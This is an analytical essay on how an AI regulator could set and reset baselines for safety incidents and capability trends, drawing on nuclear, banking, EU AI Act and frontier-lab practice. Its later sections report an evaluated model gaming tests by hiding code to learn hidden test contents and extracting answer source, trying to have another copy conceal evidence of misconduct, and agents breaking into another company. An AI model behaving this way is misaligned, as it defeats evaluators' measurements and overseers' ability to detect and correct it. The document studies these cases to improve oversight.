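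The regulator can use both a common threshold, which identifies developers whose rate is high, and a separate threshold for each developer, which identifies those whose rate has risen. Using both produces more false alarms, so when a developer crosses only its own threshold, the regulator should respond by asking for an explanation.

The committee also suggested a compromise in which plants of similar design would share a threshold. Five developers are too few to divide into groups, but a regulator could group their deployments. It could compare coding agents across all five companies, and separately compare agents that test computer security. This would make allowances for a developer that does a lot of security testing, as the third group wanted for unusual plants.

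### A fixed period

A regulator that compares a developer only with its own past will get no warning if the whole industry started from a poor level. The regulator needs a reference outside the developer to detect this, and the simplest is a fixed period. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a fixed period to define a pace of AI progress that would call for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. The company will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the Critical threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model meets it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that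 equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The framework's example is the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies a normal time of about 20 weeks.

Anthropic also began with a fixed period. The first version of its current policy, from February 2026, described compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic reports that readers found this ambiguous, because it could have meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. The company clarified the wording in April.

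Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, no longer names any years in this threshold. One way to meet it is for the company's models to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. The other is for the rate of progress to double, with AI's contribution to research plausibly explaining much of the increase. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would have expected and with the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. In the policy's hypothetical example, computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, so a doubled rate would fit two ordinary years of progress into one and produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

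The new wording removes an arbitrary date but requires a judgement about when AI's help became significant. Suppose progress was ninefold in one period and 15-fold in the next, partly because of AI. If Anthropic counts only the first period as normal, the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in a year. If it also counts the second, the threshold rises to 225-fold. Anthropic decides which period counts, and it is also the company that must act when it reaches the threshold.

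According to the essay on OpenAI's threshold, nobody can measure the threshold because the framework does not specify what a generational improvement is, when two improvements are equivalent, or how many months "several" means. Past progress is also hard to measure. Epoch AI has estimated how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At twice that pace, the interval would be 2.3 to 7.2 months, which overlaps the first. A new measurement of six months could therefore mean that the pace of progress had more than doubled or that it had not increased at all.

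At five times the old pace, the halving time would be between 0.9 and 2.9 months, well outside the original range. OpenAI's larger multiple is therefore easier to tell from normal progress on this measure, but progress has to accelerate much more to reach it. Estimating the new pace from a few months of data would add further error to both thresholds.

Fixed periods suit incident counts better, if someone counted the incidents at the time. A regulator could take the first four quarters of reporting as its reference and state every later incident rate as a multiple of the rate in that period. The public could then see whether the industry had improved, which comparing current developers with each other cannot show. The reference would become less relevant as agents took on work they did not do in the first year, and the regulator would have to say which deployments the reference still covered.

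### The most advanced models

The EU AI Act uses a moving reference. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the main criterion is "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition moves as the most advanced models improve, so legislators did not have to predict what future models could do.

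If a regulator reads the definition literally, a model that matches the best in the world this year meets it, but would fall outside it next year if newer models were far ahead. The older model could still do as much harm as before, and more people might be using it. The Act limits this effect with a fixed number, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can amend that figure as technology changes.

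For a safety indicator, the equivalent of the most advanced model is the best-performing developer. This reference rewards improvement because one company's better safeguards raise the standard for the rest. But like other peer comparisons, it cannot show when safety gets worse across all developers.

With so few developers, the best result also depends heavily on luck. If five developers each had a true rate of 3 events a quarter, the lowest count each quarter would average about 1.2. A regulator that used the lowest count as the standard would conclude that the typical developer was more than twice as bad as the best, even though their true rates were identical. It could instead use the best rate over several quarters, or the combined rate of all developers without an open investigation.

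### A chosen reference system

The regulator can also compare each model with a system it chose in advance. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, did this for AILuminate, which tests how often chatbots respond unsafely to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons built the reference from openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards.

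Four of the five grades depend on the ratio between a system's rate of unsafe responses and the reference's. If the reference responds unsafely to 2 percent of prompts, the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Unsafe responses compared with the reference | Unsafe responses if the reference's rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times as many | 3% to 6% |
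| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | Below 1% |
| Excellent | No ratio; a fixed limit | Below 0.1% |

The main advantage of using a model as the reference is that it can be run on a new test. If harder prompts double the reference model's rate of unsafe responses from 2 to 4 percent and another system's rate from 3 to 6 percent, that system keeps its grade, because only the test has changed. Openly available models suit this purpose because anyone with a copy can keep running it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic withdraw their models within months or years.

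A grade of Good on this scale, however, means that a system is about as safe as a small model from the time of the benchmark's release. As newer systems improve, more of them may reach the top grades, and the scale will then distinguish between them less well. The fixed limit for Excellent leaves some room above the reference. MLCommons could also choose a new reference, but then a system could drop from Very Good to Good even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

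A reference system also works only for tests. No one can rerun three months of customers' work with an old model to count the unauthorised actions it would have taken. For incident counts, the regulator has to use past records or other developers' figures as the baseline.

### How the largest banks' scores move

Bank regulators have already had to choose between a relative and a fixed scale for a small group of firms. They require a few dozen banks worldwide, eight of them American, to hold extra capital because each is so large that its failure could endanger the financial system. The size of this surcharge depends on a score.

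The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, bases the score on five equally weighted categories, such as size, complexity and connections with other financial firms. For each indicator in a category, it divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks:

score = (the bank's figure ÷ the sample total) × 10,000

A bank's score can therefore rise because other banks have shrunk. It can also change with exchange rates, since the Committee adds up figures in different currencies.

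The US Federal Reserve calculates this score but also requires a second method, and each bank must meet the higher of the two surcharges. The second method replaces one Basel category with a measure of short-term borrowing. For the other categories, it multiplies the bank's dollar figures by fixed coefficients, which the Federal Reserve derived from global totals for 2012 and 2013. With fixed coefficients, a bank can predict how a change in its business will affect its score, and all the banks can lower their scores at once.

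The same two formulas give different results for developer D, which reports 4 unauthorised actions out of 25 in the first quarter. The fixed coefficient below is 10,000 ÷ 25, or 400 points per event, so both scores start at 1,600.

| Quarter | Events at A, B, C, D and E | D's relative score | D's score with a fixed coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 3, 4, 13 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| E repairs its safeguards | 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 2,667 | 1,600 |
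| Every developer's first-quarter count doubles | 4, 6, 6, 8, 26 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

When E improves, D's relative score rises by two-thirds although D still has 4 events. If a penalty depended on that score, D would be penalized for E's improvement. When every count doubles, the relative score does not change, so the regulator would miss the most serious deterioration in the table.

Fixed coefficients avoid both problems but become outdated. The US economy grew by about 70 percent in dollar terms between 2013 and 2024, partly because of inflation. If a bank had grown at the same rate, the dollar-based parts of its score would have risen by as much, although its share of the economy had not changed. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said he would recommend adjusting the calculation for inflation and economic growth.

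AI agents' work could grow much faster than the economy. If D's agent-hours doubled every year at the same event rate, its 4 events a quarter would become 16 after two years, and its fixed-coefficient score would quadruple. Dividing events by agent-hours corrects for this growth. But if the regulator is concerned with total harm, 16 break-ins are still worse than 4, so the regulator should publish the count as well as the rate. Of the two bank methods, the fixed one is the better model for a threshold with consequences, because a developer's result then depends on its own conduct. The relative score is useful for showing where the industry's incidents are concentrated.

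### Why almost every reactor is now Green

A fixed reference eventually needs a reset, but reactor oversight shows that it is hard to know when. Its thresholds date largely from the late 1990s, and plants now seldom cross them. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), staff counted 84 inspection findings above Green from 2015 to 2024, about one a year for every 11 reactors. They announced a complete evaluation of the performance indicators for 2025, the first since 2006, and expected to develop new indicators.

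The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that soon after starting the evaluation, staff realised that replacing the whole set of indicators would not bring the expected benefits. Industry representatives had told them that the agency already had access to the plant data it needed. Staff turned to cutting inspections instead and decided to review the existing indicators one at a time from January 2026.

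The staff paper argues that the Green results reflect real improvement. Its best evidence is the number of accident precursors, which are events or equipment problems that the NRC, using its risk models, rates as possible steps toward an accident. The criteria for counting them have stayed much the same since 2000, and the annual number has fallen by about 60 percent. Unplanned and other scrams have averaged about half as many since 2020 as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Thirteen reactors closed during the period and four started or restarted, but staff found essentially the same trends per reactor.

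Other figures are harder to interpret. Findings above Green fell by about 70 percent between 2000–2014 and 2015–2024. The NRC attributes much of this to plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous, but some to revised thresholds for security findings. The number of Green findings depended even more on the agency's own practice. Findings that came to light because they affected equipment or operations fell by 25 to 50 percent over 20 years. Those that inspectors had to identify fell much more sharply than these from 2015 to 2020, then rose more. Inspectors had changed what they counted as a minor issue, and the pandemic had interrupted their work.

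Indicator values above Green fell by 86 percent between the same two periods. Plant performance may have improved much less, because a change in average performance produces a larger proportional change in how often plants cross a threshold at the edge of the normal range. If a plant's average falls from 1 scram a year to 0.5, its chance of exceeding 3 in a year falls from 1.9 percent to 0.18 percent, or by about 90 percent.

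By the same calculation, if that plant deteriorates and its rate doubles, returning to 1 a year, it will still cross the threshold in only 1.9 percent of years. So the indicator can become less useful for distinguishing between plants or detecting that one is getting worse, even as the plants become safer. The committee members who complained in 2000 that nearly everything would be Green had foreseen this problem.

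The overall ratings also vary little between reactors. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), published by an anti-nuclear group, averages each reactor's position in the NRC's five columns from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023. The average for all reactors was 1.22, and 90 of the 106 scored 1.30 or less. The ratings separated out a few poor performers, such as Fort Calhoun in Nebraska at 2.28, but barely distinguished the rest. Vogtle 3 shares first place after only five months of commercial operation.

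The NRC can tolerate a weak signal from each plant because it can also look at the whole fleet. At 0.5 scrams per reactor a year, 95 reactors would have about 48, and a doubling to 95 would be unmistakable. Five AI developers with 0.5 events each a year would average 2.5 in total. If that doubled to 5, a rule with a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent would detect the increase in only 38 percent of years.

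### Fewer findings after fewer inspections

In March 2026 the commissioners accepted that the improvement was real and approved the inspection cuts. In his vote, *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver cites the falling numbers of scrams, precursors and results above Green as grounds for less oversight. He also notes that new criteria for screening out minor issues will probably reduce the number of Green findings in public reports. Anyone who compares totals from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new criteria for an improvement in plant safety.

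The cuts may also affect the more serious findings. NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety produced 29 of the 84 findings above Green, or about 35 percent. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, a CNN report by Nilsen from before the vote, describes an internal document that proposed cutting inspection hours by 48 percent for security, 56 percent for emergency preparedness and 38 percent for radiation safety, compared with 30 percent for reactor safety.

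Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the proposal to staff by saying that these programmes were mature and yielded few findings. They did yield few, with 29 in ten years. But an NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found problems that the plants had missed, some of them significant. If findings in these areas fall further after 2026, it will be impossible to tell from that alone whether the plants improved or inspectors looked less.

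The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) orders staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, with completion planned for December 2028. It also allows them to adjust inspections again after a "significant decline in safety performance". It does not specify how large the decline must be, or in which indicator, so whoever is in charge at the time will have to decide. Inspectors will also have had fewer hours in which to notice a decline.

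### Stated triggers for a reset

An AI regulator should write its triggers down in advance, as with the review of a provisional threshold. The ACRS gave similar advice in 2000. It expected the thresholds to need changes and warned that resistance to change might become substantial once the process was running, so it urged staff to make the process easy to change.

A clear reason to reset a baseline is that the thing being measured has changed. The NRC once had an indicator for the reliability of the sirens that warn people living near a nuclear plant. Authorities then began to rely on a national system that sends alerts by other means. In the *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*, NRC staff considered siren maintenance less relevant and proposed retiring the indicator. For AI, a new monitoring tool or type of deployment can have the same effect.

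A lasting improvement across the industry is another reason to reset the norm. Suppose the norm is 3 events per million agent-hours and the five developers log 20 million agent-hours in a year, so the regulator expects 60 events. If the norm still held, a total of 40 or fewer would occur in only about 0.4 percent of years. A total that low is good evidence that the true rate has fallen, as long as the developers searched for incidents as thoroughly as before. The new norm would be about 2, and the threshold for a developer with one million agent-hours would drop from 7 to 6.

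An unusually high count should not immediately loosen the threshold. If the norm still held, the chance of 80 or more events would be about 0.8 percent. That many events would mean that the industry had become less safe, that developers were detecting more, or that their work had changed. The regulator should find out which before raising the norm, because a higher norm would make any of these changes look normal.

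| Trigger | Evidence that the regulator needs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New detection method | Planted violations or old records show that the new monitor finds a larger share | Recalculate the old counts with the new monitor, then reset |
| New type of deployment | It accounts for more than a quarter of all agent-hours | Set an expected rate for it and keep the norm for other work |
| Industry-wide improvement | 40 or fewer events when the norm predicts 60, with no drop in monitoring | Tighten the lowest threshold |
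| Industry-wide deterioration | 80 or more events when the norm predicts 60 | Investigate and leave the threshold unchanged |

The share of a quarter and the totals of 40 and 80 are examples, and a regulator with more data could choose better ones. Tightening after an improvement also has a drawback, because developers will learn that good results bring stricter limits. This is the same upward pressure that worried the committee's third group. The regulator can reduce it by resetting only the lowest threshold, the one that prompts questions, and keeping the limit for penalties fixed.

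### Running the old and new baselines together

Before replacing a baseline, the regulator should apply the old and new ones to the same records and publish the differences. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made this comparison in retrospect for themes in inspection findings, such as repeated human errors at one plant. Until 2015, four findings with the same detailed cause within 12 months counted as a theme. The agency then raised the threshold to six and added a broader category. Applied to the data since 2015, the old criteria produced 89 themes, while the new ones produced 6 for detailed causes and 12 for the broader category.

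Staff judged the stricter criteria effective, partly because half of the 89 themes lasted only one assessment period and plants had corrected the problems without NRC intervention. But the NRC also cites an earlier review in which plants that reached the threshold for a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave the best column within the next year. Some of the themes that disappeared may therefore have been useful warnings. The regulator has to check which alarms came before real trouble, as well as compare how many there were.

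Four quarters of overlap would be a reasonable minimum for AI developers. In the example above, a developer whose rate tripled from 2 to 6 would reach the old threshold of 7 in 39 percent of quarters and the new threshold of 6 in 55 percent. If its rate stayed at 2, the new threshold would raise false alarms from 0.5 to 1.7 percent of quarters. During the overlap, the old threshold should decide the official response so that developers know which rule applies.

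### No reset straight after a breach

The worst time to change a threshold is just after someone has crossed it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) said that the company's models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. By 18 August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains this threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

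OpenAI had reasons to revise its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework dated from 2023 and that the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI denied that the break-in was the only cause and said it was applying tougher safeguards. Crossing a threshold can also reveal that it was badly set. But when the company that crossed a threshold also revises it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was necessary or just convenient.

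The company still applied the old threshold to its next decision. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework, the first model the company had placed at that level. A regulator can require this order. After a breach, the threshold in force on the day of the breach governs the investigation and the response, even if work on a new one has already begun. The new threshold applies only to later quarters and, as with a provisional threshold, the data used to set it exclude the breach until the investigation ends.

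The regulator may still need to act at once if a breach shows that a threshold was too lenient. It can add a temporary requirement, such as more frequent reports, without changing the baseline.

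## Following a trend across new models and changed tests

A regulator that has chosen an indicator and a reference still has to compare this year's values with last year's. Two kinds of change can break the series. A developer may replace its model, and the regulator wants to measure the effect. Or someone may change the test, the software that runs it or the scoring rule, which can alter the value even if the model stays the same. Both often happen in the same quarter, so the regulator has to work out how much each contributed.

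### Three changes of measurement in 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how long a task AI agents can handle. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

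Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026, the time-horizon calculation mistakenly penalized steep curves, so the fitted curves were too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, which made their time horizons too long. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on older models, according to METR (2026).

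Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 12 hours or more. A model measured at 14 hours would drop to 11.2 after a 20 percent downward correction and no longer be subject to them, although its behaviour had not changed. Because the size of the error varied between models, the regulator would have to recalculate every past value from the original results rather than lower the threshold by 20 percent.

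The correction matters much less for the long-term trend. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, new models would take about five weeks to make up for a 20 percent cut.

The fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter time horizon. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. A regulator should therefore look at the results for each range of task lengths before acting on a small change in the time horizon.

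In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same test software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
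|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. With a 12-hour threshold, the model would need the extra safeguards under the other two scoring rules but not under the usual one. The regulator should therefore set the scoring rule before the test. It should also publish the cheating rate as a separate indicator, since a rule that counts cheating as failure can keep a model below a capability threshold because it cheated.

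The third case, from September, concerns test software. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with another version. The standard software carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

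Those two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with one software setup and 98.6 percent with the other. At the lowest, it scored 35.2 and 96.7 percent, so the software made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed its history, although the model itself did not change.

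TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the standard software, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7 percent on the same software.

If a regulator set a capability threshold at 80 percent, Astra would score below it with the standard software and above it with the other version. To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, the regulator should use the higher score, since OpenAI says its products use the same two settings. To follow a trend, the regulator should use the same software for every model. ARC Prize plans to publish both results, each with its test conditions.

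The remedy depends on what has changed. METR could correct its curves because it had kept the results. Applying a new rule on cheating to old models would require the full record of each run, because a list of passes and failures does not show how a model reached its answers. After a software change, someone has to run the old models again. METR says an evaluation of about 1,000 runs typically takes at least one to two weeks.

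### Linking two tests with an anchor model

When a test changes, the regulator can link the old and new versions by running an older model, called an anchor model, on both. Exam boards do something similar when they repeat some questions from one year to the next. When METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had results for Claude Opus 4.5 on both versions, so that model could have served as an anchor.

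Suppose the anchor model scores 40 percent on the old test and 25 percent on the new one. Its successor takes only the new test and scores 35 percent. The anchor's lower score on the new test shows that the new test is harder, so the drop from 40 to 35 percent is not evidence of a decline.

Adding 15 points to every new score would be a poor correction, because a model with 90 percent on the new test would then have 105 percent on the old. A better method uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

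log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The anchor's log-odds are −0.41 on the old test and −1.10 on the new one, a difference of 0.69. The successor's 35 percent on the new test corresponds to log-odds of −0.62. Adding 0.69 gives 0.07, which converts to about 52 percent on the old scale, up from 40 percent.

By the same calculation, a threshold of 50 percent on the old test becomes 33 percent on the new one, and the successor has crossed it. If the regulator had left the threshold at 50 percent, it would have missed this because the new test is harder.

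The method assumes that the new test is harder by the same amount for every model. That is reasonable if the new tasks resemble the old ones. If the old test covered coding and the new one adds web browsing, the difference will depend on how good each model is at browsing, so the regulator should start a separate series.

### Why one anchor is not enough

The difference of 0.69 is itself an estimate. If the anchor made 100 independent attempts on each test, the standard error of the difference is

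√(1/(100 × 0.40 × 0.60) + 1/(100 × 0.25 × 0.75)) ≈ 0.31

The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 0.09 to 1.30. The successor's score on the old scale could therefore be anywhere from 37 to 66 percent, even if its new score were exact. Every later model's converted score has the same error in the same direction, so testing more new models does not average it out. Four anchors with similar scores would halve the error and narrow the range to 44 to 59 percent.

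Errors also build up when the regulator links each version of a test only to the one before. After four revisions, each with a standard error of 0.31, the total standard error is about 0.62. Linking every version directly to the first avoids this, but only while the anchor still gets a useful score. An anchor that succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts has a standard error of about 1 on that test alone. The regulator should therefore add stronger anchors before the old ones' scores fall close to zero.

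More attempts do not help if the anchor is unusual. METR recalculated its time horizons without the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public. Most models' time horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on a few public AI research tasks. METR thought these results looked legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks.

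If METR had switched to private tasks and used Opus 4.6 as its only anchor, it would have concluded that the change lowers every model's value by 40 percent. It would then have converted a later model's time horizon of 10 hours on private tasks to 16.7 hours on the full set, whereas most other anchors would have given roughly 9 to 11. With anchors from several developers, the regulator can notice when one gives a very different result and look for the reason before deciding whether to leave that anchor out.

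### Epoch AI's capability index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, at once, and Epoch AI uses this approach for its capability index. Any model with results on two benchmarks helps to link them, so the series does not depend on a single anchor. Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer, paid for the work and employs two of the five authors.

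The method gives each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the expected scores would be 31 percent for GPT-4 and 79 percent for GPT-5.

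The equation uses only differences between C and D, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to 1. They then chose the other values to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is less than one-fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table, so the method relies on overlap in the benchmarks that different models took. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests. On the resulting scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

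The method's main simplification is to describe everything a model can do with one number. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would in effect count it twice. Most models score so low on the newest tests that the method probably overestimates how hard those tests are.

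Some of the index's data have the same problem seen with ARC-AGI-3, because Epoch AI ran some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions but took other results from outside sources that often used different software for different models. A regulator could use only results with matching conditions, but it would then have fewer overlaps. Because the method estimates all the values together, new results can change the figures for old models. The regulator should therefore date each edition and recalculate the whole series when it publishes a new one.

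The index could help a regulator notice a sudden change in the pace of AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the simulated pace had not changed, the method still showed an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. On its own, it would be a poor way to decide whether a developer had reached a threshold like Anthropic's, which depends on a doubling in the rate of progress.

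### Capability trends and safety trends

A capability index, like a capability threshold, does not measure how well developers control their models. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, yet it found a record rate of cheating. METR's tests do not fully measure the model's conduct either, because they focused on capability, which METR considers the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models.

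A regulator could apply the same equation to safety tests, but a single number would suit them even less. A new model may refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor but also exceed its permissions more often. An index that averages the two could stay level and hide the second change, so it is safer to keep a separate series for each kind of failure.

A falling failure rate is also hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was open enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct, and METR saw the model reason about the test environment. A regulator should therefore check any improvement in test results against incident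 counts from real use and the share of planted violations that the developer's monitor finds.

### Whether old models remain available

An anchor model is useful only if someone can still run it. After withdrawing a model from outside use, a developer may still have its parameters, the numbers learned in training. Anthropic pledged in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserving them does not by itself let a regulator or outside tester run the model.

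The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. The chapter sets no such period for keeping the model itself, and its security duties end once the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

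Openly available models avoid this problem, but they may be too weak to anchor a difficult test. A regulator could require developers to keep each major release in working order, with its original test software, for two years after withdrawal. It could also introduce new test versions while the anchors are still in service.

The anchor model also needs a result on the old test. METR does not measure every release, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without time horizons. If METR replaced its test and no longer had access to those models, it could not use them to link the two versions.

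### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

Once the measurements are comparable, the regulator can ask how a new model differs from the one it replaces. In 2025, METR compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with GPT-5. For the threats it was studying, METR judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement, with no changes in design or training incentives that were critical to those risks. The new model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, 18 percent longer than GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

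The lack of a statistically significant difference in a safety indicator doesn't show that a new model is as safe as the old one. Suppose the old model exceeds its permissions in 5 of 100 runs and the new one in 10 of 100. The observed rate has doubled, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. If passing requires only that no significant difference is found, a developer could pass by running too few tests.

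Clinical trials use a non-inferiority test for this problem. For example, a new drug may have fewer side effects than the existing one, and its maker needs to show that it works almost as well. Before the trial, the regulator sets a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness it would accept. The drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness lies on the acceptable side of that margin, so a small trial with a wide interval tends to fail.

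For an AI model that exceeds its permissions in 5 percent of runs, a 10 percent margin would allow its successor a rate of up to 5.5 percent. If the two models are equally safe, the number of runs needed for each is roughly

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

where p is the failure rate. The figure of 1.96 sets a 95 percent confidence interval, and 0.84 gives an equally safe successor an 80 percent chance of passing. With p = 0.05 and a margin of 0.005, each model needs about 30,000 runs. If the regulator allowed a rate of up to 7.5 percent, about 1,200 would be enough. The narrower margin may be practical for short automated tests, but it would be very expensive for tasks that take an agent hours.

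Comparing each new model only with its latest predecessor can also let safety decline gradually. If each release may have a failure rate 10 percent higher than the last, the rate after six releases could be 77 percent higher than the original, since 1.1⁶ is about 1.77. Clinical-trial statisticians call this biocreep. It can happen when each new drug becomes the standard for testing the next, and small losses add up.

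The next table starts from a failure rate of 5 percent and makes each release as bad as the margin allows.

| Release | Failure rate | Increase over predecessor | Increase over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 6.1% | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 6.7% | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 7.3% | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 8.1% | 10% | 61% |
| Sixth | 8.9% | 10% | 77% |

With a fixed anchor and the same 10 percent margin, a regulator would detect the decline at the second release, when the failure rate is 21 percent above the original. If it compared only successive models, it could allow all six steps in less than a year at the pace of Anthropic's 2025 releases.

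The regulator should compare each new model with its predecessor as well as with the fixed anchor. Suppose the anchor fails in 5 percent of runs and a later model improves to 2 percent. If that model's successor returns to 5 percent, it would pass against the anchor even though failures have more than doubled in one release. Comparing it with its predecessor would reveal the decline. When the anchor becomes too old to run, the regulator should choose a replacement that is at least as safe as the original, because a less safe one would permanently lower the standard.

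### Safe reference models in the EU code

The EU's code of practice lets developers do less work on a new model if it resembles one they have already assessed. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. These companies may compare a new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each major risk, such as help with cyberattacks or loss of human control.

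A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received the developer's report on the model. The developer must know the model's design, abilities and safeguards in detail. Under the code, a developer is assumed to have this knowledge of its own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

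Samwald and colleagues then set three conditions for treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer":

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
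- There are no known differences in design, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If a new model qualifies, the developer does not have to arrange independent external tests for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to monitor the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of that report for a qualifying model.

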